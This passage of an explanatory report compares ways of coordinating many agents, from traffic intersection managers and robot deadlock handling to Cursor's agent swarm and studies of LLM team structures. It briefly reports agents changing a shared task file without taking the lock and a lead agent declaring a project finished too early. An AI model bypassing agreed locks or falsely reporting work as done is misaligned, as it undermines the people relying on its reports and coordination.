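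Another weakness is that the original method requires all robots to move at the same moment. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) lists this among the method's conditions, along with every robot having a map, knowing where it is and being able to communicate with robots up to two cells away.

Real robots often can't leave a cell immediately, because many have to turn before they can drive in a new direction. Tao, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, explain that a robot may agree to move out of a cell and then spend the next step turning, which leaves the cell occupied. This can bring back deadlock or cause livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress, for instance because they repeatedly push one another away from their goals.

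Tao and colleagues added one mechanism that detects robots blocking each other and makes some of them give way, and another that uses the history of pushes to break repeated patterns. Their method planned routes for up to 1,000 robots within seconds. The fixes show that a simple yielding rule can depend heavily on an assumption its designers barely noticed, here that a robot that agrees to leave will be gone by the next step.

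Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, compared fixed rules with behaviour that robots had learned in simulation. Fixed rules remained competitive in simple layouts or where robots had plenty of room, and they needed less computing power. Learned behaviour did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together but acted separately.

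Robots with learned behaviour also get stuck, and a central observer can help. *LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a short log of the robots' planned positions to find any robots that had stopped or were wandering without reaching their goals. For each stuck group, the model either chose one robot to lead while the others yielded, or had them all spread out. Okumura's method then turned these priorities into collision-free moves.

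In a simulated warehouse with 64 robots, using the observer raised the share of tests in which every robot reached its goal in time from 1% to 83% for one learned method and from 14% to 74% for another. With four robots, the learned methods already succeeded in 99% of tests without the observer, so it could improve them very little.

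## How a central arbiter allocates turns

A full central arbiter decides on every request before the agent moves, whereas the observer in LLMDR steps in only after robots get stuck. One of the most detailed designs is in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008), which simulates driverless cars at a junction with no lights or signs.

### Reserving a path through a junction

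Each junction has its own intersection manager, a program that takes reservations from cars. A car may not enter the junction without a reservation.

1. As the car approaches, it sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its lane and turn, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them, one moment at a time.
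3. If the path needs a tile that another car has reserved for that moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which also tells the car how to accelerate inside the junction.
4. A rejected car slows down and asks again. A car that can no longer keep its reservation cancels it and requests another.

Suppose car A has reserved the centre tile from 10.0 to 10.4 seconds, and the manager keeps a margin of 0.25 seconds between cars. Car B requests the same tile from 10.2 seconds, and the manager rejects the request. If car B slows down, without stopping, to arrive half a second later, it can request the tile from 10.7 seconds, and the manager accepts.

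In early versions, a car near the back of a lane could reserve the tiles that the car at the front needed. The front car then couldn't go, and it blocked the car behind from using its reservation. Any arbiter could have this problem. The manager now uses each car's speed and arrival time to estimate its distance from the intersection. After rejecting a car 60 metres away, for example, it ignores requests from cars farther back in that lane until a nearer car gets a reservation.

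Rejected cars could also overload the manager by sending new requests immediately. After rejecting a car, the manager therefore ignores that car's requests for half a second or half the time until it would arrive, whichever is shorter, so the cars closest to the junction can retry most often.

Tile size also affects delays. With a single tile, only one car can cross at a time, even if two cars are going in opposite directions and their paths never meet. Smaller tiles usually reduce delays, but on a junction with two lanes each way, a 3-by-3 grid caused longer delays than a 2-by-2 grid, because an odd number of rows makes cars going in opposite directions compete for the middle row. Locking a whole repository causes the same problem as using a single tile, since agents have to wait for each other even when their work doesn't overlap.

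### Delays in the simulations

Dresner and Stone first compared a simple version of the system with traffic lights on 10-, 30- and 50-second cycles, at a junction with one lane each way. At the heaviest traffic tested, more cars arrived than the lights could handle on any of the three cycles. The reservation system with a 2-by-2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

In a fuller version with three lanes each way and turning cars, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. An all-way stop added about 3 seconds in light traffic and more as traffic grew. Dresner and Stone report that overall delay fell by a factor of up to about 100.

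That comparison probably overstates the benefit of reservations. The simulated cars arrived at random, which suits a system that handles them one by one. In cities, engineers can time a series of lights so that cars arrive in groups just as each light turns green. For this reason, Dresner (2009) warned in *Autonomous Intersection Management* that his results were not a definitive comparison.

The system also depends on cars following the protocol and arriving when they say they will, within a small margin. Cars must ignore other cars they detect inside the junction, since the manager schedules near misses that would otherwise make them brake. This removes the independent check that a human driver provides, so a breakdown inside the junction could be much more dangerous.

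Lost messages only cause delay, because a car whose request or confirmation goes missing has no reservation and doesn't enter the intersection. Dresner and Stone assume that digital signatures will expose corrupted messages.

Human drivers can't send requests, so the manager can run ordinary traffic lights for them and let driverless cars cross on red when they have a reservation. In the simulations, average delay fell as the share of human drivers fell, but most of the improvement came only when that share was below 10%. An arbiter for software agents would probably also lose much of its value if many agents didn't use it.

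### A junction with no manager

The same research group also designed a system without an arbiter. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes it as a cheaper option for small junctions, where an arbiter might not be worth installing.

Within 75 metres of the junction, each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim that gives its lane, its turn, and the times when it will enter and leave. Two claims conflict if their paths cross and their times overlap. A yielding rule then decides which has priority:

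- A car stopped at the junction goes before one that is still moving.
- Between two moving cars, the one that will leave the junction first has priority.
- Between two stopped cars, the one on the right has priority. If neither is on the right, a car going straight goes before one that is turning.
- If these rules don't settle it, the car with the lower identification number goes first.

A car may enter only after broadcasting its claim for at least 0.4 seconds, and only if no other claim beats it. If another claim does beat it, the car claims a later time. This helps with the four-car standoff because claims for different times don't conflict. The cars could still get stuck if all four kept moving their claims to the same later time.

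VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated a junction with one lane each way. Traffic is the total number of cars arriving per second:

| Traffic | Peer-to-peer claims | All-way stop | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Almost no delay | Delay of about 3 seconds or more | Delay of about 18 seconds |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | Cars often slow but rarely stop | Queues form | Almost no change |
| Above 0.35 | Works much like an all-way stop, then backs up at about 0.4 | Deadlocks | Slightly longer delay |

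The peer-to-peer system did best in light traffic, but above about 0.4 cars per second VanMiddlesworth and colleagues recommend an arbiter.

Dresner later tested both of the group's systems in a newer simulator. With one lane each way, the peer-to-peer system reached its limit at about 0.08 cars per second per lane (0.32 for the whole junction) and the manager at about 0.18 (0.72), so the manager could handle more than twice as much traffic. Adding a second lane in each direction hardly changed the peer-to-peer system's total capacity, because each car crossed more lanes and blocked more of the other cars. The manager's total capacity kept rising with more lanes.

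The two systems also differ when messages don't arrive. A car waits if it receives nothing from a central manager, whereas in the peer-to-peer system it goes if it receives no competing claim. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested the peer-to-peer system at 0.3 cars per second while discarding some messages. It worked normally when fewer than 40% were lost. With losses of 40 to 60%, 5 of 1,200 half-hour runs had collisions, and with losses of 70%, 7 of 200 did.

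The system tolerates so much message loss because cars repeat their claims. If a car sends its claim ten times and each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, another car misses all ten only about once in 10,000. At a 70% chance of loss, it misses all ten about once in 35. Repetition helps much less when a single fault, such as a broken receiver, blocks every message. It is therefore safer for AI agents that can't undo their actions to treat silence as a refusal, though they will all have to stop if the arbiter stops.

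### What an arbiter can do with all the requests

Both systems described so far mostly serve agents in the order they ask or arrive. An arbiter with several pending requests can also consider which order would work best for the whole group.

A central arbiter can rank requests by urgency. Dresner and Stone's intersection manager gives priority to ambulances by granting reservations only to cars in lanes with an approaching emergency vehicle. This clears the cars ahead of the ambulance, which could be trapped behind stopped cars if the manager rejected all other requests. An arbiter for a code repository could similarly speed up an urgent fix by first merging the changes it depends on. A yielding rule can also rank agents, as when drivers pull over for a siren, but only if every agent can tell who ranks higher.

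Agents may exaggerate how urgent their requests are. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) proposes making cars bid money for reservations. The manager collects bids for a short time, then spends one second looking for the set of compatible requests with the highest total bid. Suppose car 1 bids $5 and conflicts with cars 2 and 3, which bid $3 each and don't conflict with each other. Cars 2 and 3 win because their total is $6. Under first come, first served, car 1 could have made both wait by asking first.

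Bidding makes exaggeration expensive, but it favours people with more money. Because the manager can't withdraw a confirmed reservation, a high bid that arrives late may still lose to an earlier, lower one.

Grouping compatible requests can also raise capacity. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) analyses two single-lane roads that cross. A car needs a larger gap behind one that is crossing its path than behind one it is following, so each switch from one road to the other adds about 1.5 seconds. If six cars alternate between the roads, the five switches add about 7.4 seconds. If three cars go from one road and then three from the other, there is only one switch.

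Their results for average delay were:

| Cars per second | Fixed traffic light | First come, first served | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.49 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

First come, first served greatly reduced delays compared with the traffic light but barely increased capacity. As the groups of cars got larger, capacity approached twice that of the light. Tachet and colleagues limited the size of the groups so that a busy road couldn't shut out a quiet one.

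Other research suggests that an arbiter needs more than a simple queue to beat traffic lights in heavy traffic. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, cites a theoretical capacity of 1,667 vehicles an hour for first-come reservations, compared with 1,700 to 1,900 for signals. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives theoretical and realistic examples in which signals do better. A traffic light already groups cars by letting a whole line through before switching.

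An arbiter can also account for effects that an agent can't see. In Dresner's later design, the manager monitors the space beyond each exit. Suppose it allows 25 metres of cars in an exit lane and 18 metres are already in use, leaving 7. A car that is 3 metres long and needs 10 metres to stop would take up 13 metres, so the manager rejects it even if the junction itself is empty. This keeps the car from crossing the junction only to meet a queue on the other side. A software arbiter could likewise hold back merges when the next stage, such as final testing, is full.

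Finally, an arbiter can keep one record of requests and decisions. Dresner and Stone say that one of the main benefits of their protocol is that people can monitor a single channel. The operator can also change the manager's policy without changing the cars, because the only information a car needs is whether it has a reservation. Changing a yielding rule means updating every agent, and some may still follow the old rule in the meantime.

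### Locks, merge queues and leads

A lock is the simplest arbiter in software. It records which agent holds a resource, and other agents must wait until that agent releases it. An ordinary lock can't reserve the resource for later use. Dresner and Stone criticised an earlier junction design for the same limitation. In that design, a car needed a token for every point where its path might cross another car's, and it couldn't reserve a token that another car was holding. It might therefore slow down for a token that would have been free by the time it arrived.

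Reservations are harder for coding agents than for cars. A car a few seconds from a junction can predict its arrival quite precisely, but an agent may not know whether a bug will take two minutes or an hour to fix. Calendars are easier because each meeting already has a start and an end.

Under optimistic concurrency control, the arbiter only checks whether a file has changed since an agent read it. Any agent can read the file and start work without waiting for a lock, but the arbiter rejects the agent's change if the file has changed in the meantime. The agent then has to redo some work, so this method suits resources that agents rarely change at the same time.

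A merge queue resembles the reservation system more closely, since it checks each change against those ahead of it. However, it detects a conflict only after a coding agent has written the change, whereas the reservation system detects one before the car reaches the junction.

Rebuilding the queue after a failure can also delay good work. If 20 changes are waiting and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 19 ahead of the last change will fail. If one does, the last agent must wait for another round of tests, even if its own change has no faults.

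A lead can act earlier than a lock or a merge queue. It can give two agents different tasks before they ask for the same file, or tell one agent to wait until the other has finished a function that the first one needs. To do this, the lead has to understand the work, which usually requires a language model, so each decision is slower than a lock's and more likely to be wrong.

### How many agents one arbiter can serve

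An arbiter can become overloaded suddenly. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of L per second, and the arbiter handles them in order at an average rate of M per second, with decision times that follow an exponential distribution.

If a new request finds N others in the system on average, the mean time until its own decision is T = (N + 1)/M. In a steady state, N is also equal to L × T, the number of requests that arrive during that time. Substituting this for N gives:

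T = 1/(M − L)

Suppose an arbiter can decide 10 requests a second and each agent asks once every 12.5 seconds on average:

| Agents | Requests per second | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.17 s |
| 100 | 8 | 0.5 s |
| 120 | 9.6 | 2.5 s |
| 124 | 9.92 | 12.5 s |
| 125 | 10 | Grows without limit |

Going from 100 to 120 agents increases requests by 20% but makes the mean time five times as long. With 125 agents, the arbiter has no spare capacity to recover from busy periods, so the queue keeps growing.

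The formula is sensitive to its assumptions. If every decision took exactly a tenth of a second, the mean time with 120 agents would be 1.3 seconds instead of 2.5. Waits are longer when requests arrive in bursts. If 120 copies of the same agent all asked at once, the last would wait 12 seconds and the average wait would be about 6 seconds.

Repeated requests also add to the arbiter's load. If the arbiter rejected 20% of requests and agents always retried, it would receive 1.25 requests for each one it granted. The 100 agents would then send 10 requests a second, reaching the limit that 125 agents reached without rejections. Making rejected agents wait before retrying, as Dresner and Stone do, reduces repeated requests if the conflict clears in the meantime.

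If each agent stops work until it gets an answer, the agents slow down to the arbiter's pace and the queue can't grow without limit. With 250 agents and 10 decisions a second, each agent would get an answer about every 25 seconds, however quickly it worked in between.

A language model would reach its limit much sooner than a simple program. If a lead needed five seconds for each decision, three agents each asking every 12.5 seconds would overload it. It could handle 100 agents if each asked every ten minutes, but they would wait an average of 30 seconds for a decision. A lead therefore needs to assign fairly large tasks or leave small decisions to the agents.

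### Splitting the arbiter

Dresner and Stone proposed a separate manager for each junction because they thought a single computer for a whole city couldn't handle all the cars and would be too sensitive a point of failure. The system is therefore central within a junction but mostly decentralised across the city.

Splitting the files into regions, each with its own arbiter, works well when most requests concern only one region. Suppose 200 agents send 16 requests a second in total, and two arbiters each manage half of the files and can handle up to 10 requests a second. If no request involves both halves, each arbiter receives 8 requests a second, and a request takes half a second on average, including waiting.

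If 20% of requests need files from both halves, each of those requires two decisions. The arbiters must then make 19.2 decisions per second, or 9.6 each, and the mean time per decision rises to 2.5 seconds. At 25%, both arbiters reach their limit.

Requests that cross the boundary can also bring back deadlock, if two agents each hold a file from a different arbiter and wait for the file the other holds. The ordering rule for the philosophers' forks also prevents this deadlock, if every agent must ask the first arbiter before the second. The agents are then using a yielding rule again to coordinate their use of the arbiters.

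Regions may also get unequal amounts of work. When Dresner simulated six junctions in a row, each of the middle ones handled almost 50,000 crossings, compared with 21,600 for a junction on its own under the same settings. In square grids, delay per junction mostly fell as the grid grew, because the first junction spaced out the cars for the next. But delay rose at some higher traffic levels, perhaps because a queue at one junction blocked the exits of another.

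### Cursor's move from locks to planners

Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of a coding team that tried several of these methods. In early 2026, Cursor used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. The team began with the locked task file that slowed twenty agents to the output of two or three. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents also tried to take locks they already held and sometimes changed the file without taking the lock.

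A saturated arbiter would cause about this much loss of output. If each agent needed the lock for 40% of its working time, an average of at most two and a half agents could work at once, however many were waiting.

Lin's team then tried other arrangements, which Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes in more detail:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal agents with optimistic concurrency control | Less waiting, but agents chose small, safe tasks and nobody took on the hard ones |
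| A planner, a lead, workers and a judge that checked progress | Better coordination, but the slowest worker held everyone up and the plan couldn't adapt |
| One lead that also did the planning | The lead had too many jobs, stopped assigning work at times and declared the project finished too early |
| A main planner, sub-planners and workers | About 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour at its peak |

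In the final arrangement, the main planner divides the project and can give a whole part to a sub-planner, which can divide it again. Workers don't communicate with one another. Each works in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. This divides the lead role among planners by part of the project, much as Dresner and Stone gave each junction its own manager.

The second arrangement, optimistic concurrency control, removed the lock and reduced the waiting, but it couldn't make any agent responsible for a difficult task. A yielding rule would have the same limitation, since it determines which agent goes first but not which one should do the work.

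Cursor also tried using a central agent, called the integrator, to merge work, but later removed it. The integrator had to check and combine the work of hundreds of other agents, and it soon became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had only 3.6 seconds for each one. Cursor's final system assigns tasks centrally but lets workers resolve merge conflicts themselves.

Lin's team gave up some accuracy for this speed. When the team required every commit to be error-free, one small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it. The team chose instead to accept a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final repair stage before release. That is reasonable for unreleased code, but a company couldn't treat refunds or emails the same way.

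Cursor didn't compare the arrangements under the same conditions. The team also changed its models and instructions along the way, and Lin thought the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that ran them. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week, but that count doesn't measure the code's quality. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive said only that the browser "kind of works".

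## Experiments with agent teams that share one goal

Other researchers have compared team structures under more controlled conditions than Cursor did, mostly with agents that all work on one task for one user.

### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks to nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under five arrangements:

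- A single agent did everything.
- Three independent agents worked without any contact, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
- A lead divided the work among three agents, checked their results and combined them, over up to five rounds.
- Three agents in a peer-to-peer team debated for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team had a lead but also let its agents message one another.

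The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with tasks from six benchmarks. The prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. Every arrangement had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a team couldn't do better simply by using more computing power.

The results depended heavily on the task. For four of the benchmarks, the table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much the success rate rose or fell, relative to that, with a team:

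| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Peer-to-peer team | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

These are relative changes, so the 9.2% gain in web research means that success rose from 31.8% to 34.7%.

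Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, but crafting is not. A single agent can make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A team with a lead assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Because the token budget was fixed, the messages between agents also used up tokens that could have gone to the task.

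The other two benchmarks tested software work. At fixing bugs, every kind of team did 2 to 15% worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, teams with a lead agent did 19% worse than a single agent, while teams of independent agents did 2% better. Each of these benchmarks had only 20 tasks, so the result for any one model and arrangement could be off by about 20 percentage points.

Overall, teams with a lead did about as well as peer-to-peer teams. Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 47.7% for peer-to-peer teams, 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for teams with a lead and 37.0% for independent agents. The teams that communicated, with or without a lead, needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent.

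The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. The gains tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This agrees with CooperBench, where one agent given both coding tasks did about twice as well as a pair of agents. The finding also suggests that a team may not help a newer model on a task where it helped a 2025 model.

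Kim and colleagues also built an equation to predict success from the model, the task and how the team coordinated. It explained about 37% of the variation in success rates on results it hadn't been fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination improved the predictions very little.

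The equation was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing. But for three newer models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best, and was wrong all three times.

### What "17 times the errors" means

The study's best-known result is that independent agents had an error amplification factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with a lead. A single agent has a factor of 1 by definition. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result, and presents these figures as evidence that a team's structure can be a safety feature.

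Independent agents cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time. Even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The paper calls the ratio of failure rates *task-level* error amplification:

task-level factor = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The average success rates above give a factor of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for teams with a lead and 0.98 for peer-to-peer teams. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. The differences are small by either calculation, and peer-to-peer teams did slightly better than teams with a lead based on the average success rates.

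The figure of 17.2 is for *trace-level* error amplification, which the paper defines as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures between agents. The researchers estimated this work from the tokens in the agents' logs. The definition is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that independent agents had no coordination failures because they never coordinated. The researchers also used one value per arrangement for all six benchmarks, and the factor had no significant effect of its own in their equation. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how often a team will produce a harmful result.

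### Checking work and allocating turns

The paper's breakdown of errors by type gives a clearer picture of what a lead contributed:

| Type of error | Independent agents | Peer-to-peer team | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Missing context | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Numerical errors | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Coordination failures, such as conflicts over who does a task | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

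A lead agent reduced contradictions and missing context by reading the other agents' work before combining it. Agents in a peer-to-peer team got much of the same benefit by challenging one another. Nothing caught the mistakes of independent agents, because the system combined their answers without checking them.

None of these arrangements used a yielding rule. Independent agents never interacted, so they had no occasion to yield, and agents in a peer-to-peer team negotiated by debating until they agreed. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is therefore not evidence that a central arbiter is safer than a right-of-way rule. It mostly reflects whether anyone checked the teams' work.

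Checking agents' work is separate from deciding whose turn it is. Suppose agent 1 in the online shop sorts products from most to least expensive when its developer wanted the cheapest first. A lock would let the agent take its turn without catching the mistake. Dresner and Stone's intersection manager likewise decides when a car may cross without checking whether it is going to the right place. GitHub's merge queue both orders changes and tests them, but it could do either alone.

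*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes a similar distinction about the software that manages teams of coding agents. This software typically confirms that an agent followed the required steps and reported that it had finished, but not that the code is correct. A company that treats this confirmation as proof of correctness may release code that nobody has verified.

An arbiter can also check work without assigning turns. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21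 using 6.5 million.

About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, the team and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws per token. The team also had a forum, peer review and a free choice of where to look, so the experiment can't show how much the arbiter helped.

A central agent is useful for checking work only if the work passes through it and it catches mistakes. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports, from small samples, that making one agent accountable for a result mattered only when the team's procedure sent the result through that agent. Even then, it mattered only because it changed which model did the work.

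A lead that misses a mistake can also spread it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors in a team as if they were an infection, and predicts that they will increase at first when:

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the rate at which an error passes from one agent to another, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the rate at which agents recover from errors. In the paper's experiments, errors spread quickly through teams built around a central agent and more slowly through decentralised ones. Kim and colleagues found the reverse. Both results could be right if the lead agents in their study caught more mistakes, since checking lowers β. A central agent that instead passes on whatever it receives can mislead the whole team at once.

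### Fifteen steps from central to local control

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much authority a team should delegate by comparing fifteen settings, from fully central to fully decentralised. Every setting used the same five agents and the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents differed only in the system's initial ratings of their strengths, such as mathematics or language, and these ratings helped determine who did what.

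In the most centralised teams, a lead plans the work, picks an agent for each step, reviews the result and can order the step redone. In the most decentralised teams, whichever agent has the task can do it, split it or forward it to another agent.

In the 13 settings between them, a separate component first divides the task into pieces. It then sends each piece at random to either the central system or the decentralised one. A number d, from 0 to 1, controls both the size of the pieces and the odds:

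- If d is above 0 and no higher than 0.5, the pieces are small, and each has a probability of 2d of going to the decentralised system.
- If d is above 0.5 and below 1, the pieces are larger, and the probability is 2d − 1.

At 0.25, for example, about half of the small pieces go to each system, and at 0.75 about half of the larger pieces go to each. The scale jumps just above 0.5, since every piece goes to the decentralised system at 0.5 and almost every piece goes to the central one at 0.5001.

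The tasks were reasoning puzzles (BBH), competition mathematics (AIME), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level problems (RBench-T) and problems involving two investors (SMFR). MMLU-Pro appears twice because Peng and colleagues tested it once with agents that had practised on BBH and once with agents that had practised on other MMLU-Pro questions. All other results are for agents that had practised on BBH.

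| Task | Fully central | Best setting in between | Pieces sent to the decentralised system at that setting | Fully decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% | Almost all | 95.3% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 66.7% | 20% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, practised on BBH | 66.2% | 85.6% | All | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, practised on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% | 50% or almost none (tied) | 64.3% |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 73.0% | Almost none | 55.4% |
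| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | Almost none | 4.2% |

An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases. This only partly supports mixing central and local control, because in three of those five the best setting sent all or almost all of the pieces to one system. AIME is the only case where a mixture alone had the highest average accuracy.

Dividing the task may explain more of the gain than mixing the two systems. Raising d from 0 to 0.0001 still leaves almost all the work with the central system, but divides it into pieces. That change alone raised accuracy from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR and from 21.7% to 75.0% on BBH, but slightly reduced it on AIME. The 21.7% on BBH is so low for this model that the central system may have mishandled whole questions. Peng and colleagues also suggest that dividing the task may have helped, but they couldn't separate its effect from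 other changes in how the system did the work and combined the answers.

The intermediate settings also had 13 chances to produce the highest average, while the two ends had one each. With only two or three runs per setting, some of the highest averages may be due to luck. On AIME, only three of the 13 beat the fully central system. The results for RBench-T and SMFR are more convincing because all 13 beat both ends.

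Comparing the two systems on pieces of the same size is a fairer test of central control. With small pieces, the decentralised system was more accurate in three of six cases, the central system in two, and they tied in one. With larger pieces, the central system was more accurate in five of the six, although one of those leads was only 0.2 percentage points. Larger pieces leave decentralised agents with more decisions to make, and so more chances to make mistakes. Accuracy also varied more from run to run with larger pieces.

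The agents did not compete for anything in these tasks. They were all trying to find the one right answer to each question, and none had to give up a file or a turn so that another could proceed. The central system also reviewed each result, so its accuracy reflects both how it directed the agents and how it checked their work.

### Building a game with and without a chief executive

Shared code is a tougher test, because agents with the same goal can still get in one another's way. In the study that included the search for security flaws, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team had a forum and a shared code repository. The teams worked for 12 hours under one of three sets of instructions:

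- Form teams and work together.
- Form particular kinds of teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- Take assignments from one agent, which acts as chief executive.

The instructions made little difference, and all three produced bad games. The games ran at a speed unsuited to human players, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concluded that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction. A chief executive running on the same model would probably have had the same poor taste, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a better lead would have helped.

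The choice of model mattered much more to how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that merged and how much code the agents shared. An agent's code-sharing score for a file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote, so an agent that wrote 20 lines of a 100-line file scores 80%. The agent's overall score gives more weight to the files where it wrote more of the code.

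| Models | Pull requests | Sharing of code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few merged in large teams | Agents changed the same files, and often abandoned changes that conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most merged | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Agents shared a relatively large amount of code |

In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly by dividing the files among themselves, much as a designer would assign file ownership. They did this even without a lead. But a high merge rate didn't make the games any better.

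Sonnet 5 was the only model that combined frequent merging with a lot of shared code. This shows that agents don't have to avoid one another to get their changes merged, although the evidence comes from one model on one project.

Anthropic averaged both measures over the three sets of instructions, so we can't tell from them whether having a chief executive reduced the number of conflicts. In addition, the chief executive's role was to assign work, which is different from deciding whose change merges first. It could have given two agents separate tasks and still left them to resolve a conflict over the same file.

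An early version of the experiment shows why even agents with a common goal need some way to differ. When 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A rule that added each agent's number to the name, or a lead that assigned the names, would have kept the branches separate.

### When a lead helps

The three experiments provide little evidence that putting one agent in charge is enough to make a team do better. In the first, teams with a lead and peer-to-peer teams had almost the same average success. In the second, the best setting varied with the task, and in the third, a chief executive made little difference. Leads were most useful when the task divided easily and somebody needed to check and combine the results, as in financial analysis.

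Other experiments also found that teams can manage without a lead to assign roles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of coordinating 4 to 256 agents. The best was a hybrid in which agents chose their own roles within a set procedure. It beat a central coordinator by 14% and, in a smaller pilot, beat a fully decentralised arrangement by 44%. A shared procedure may therefore provide much of the order that a lead would.

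A team without a lead can also grow large if its agents don't have to read everything the others write. Kim and colleagues predicted that a ten-agent team would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent seven. But in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents running a small open model posted their findings to a shared datastore, with nobody assigning jobs, and the team kept improving up to 128 agents. Other designs in the same test got little or no benefit from extra agents, which the paper attributes to agents having to read more and more text. The datastore is central, but it only stores information and doesn't decide which agent goes first.

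Agents that share a goal also have little reason to exaggerate how urgent their work is or to refuse to give way, so an arbiter has few disputes to settle. They can still block one another by accident, as the Gemini agents playing philosophers in DPBench did until they had a rule about which fork to take first.

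## Experiments with agents that serve different users

Drivers who meet at a junction have separate destinations, and each would rather go first. Agents that work for different people are in a similar position, because giving one user what they want may leave less for the others. These agents are a closer match for traffic than the teams in the previous section, whose agents all worked towards the same result.

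This situation already arises in ordinary products. In a blog post about their research, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) note that the food delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add to one group order, and that the messaging service Slack now lets coding agents join channels used by a whole team.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where users compete for a limited resource but could reach a sensible compromise. They compared three main arrangements:

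- A coordinator does the work for every user itself.
- In a silent team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can't message one another.
- In a peer-to-peer team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can exchange messages.

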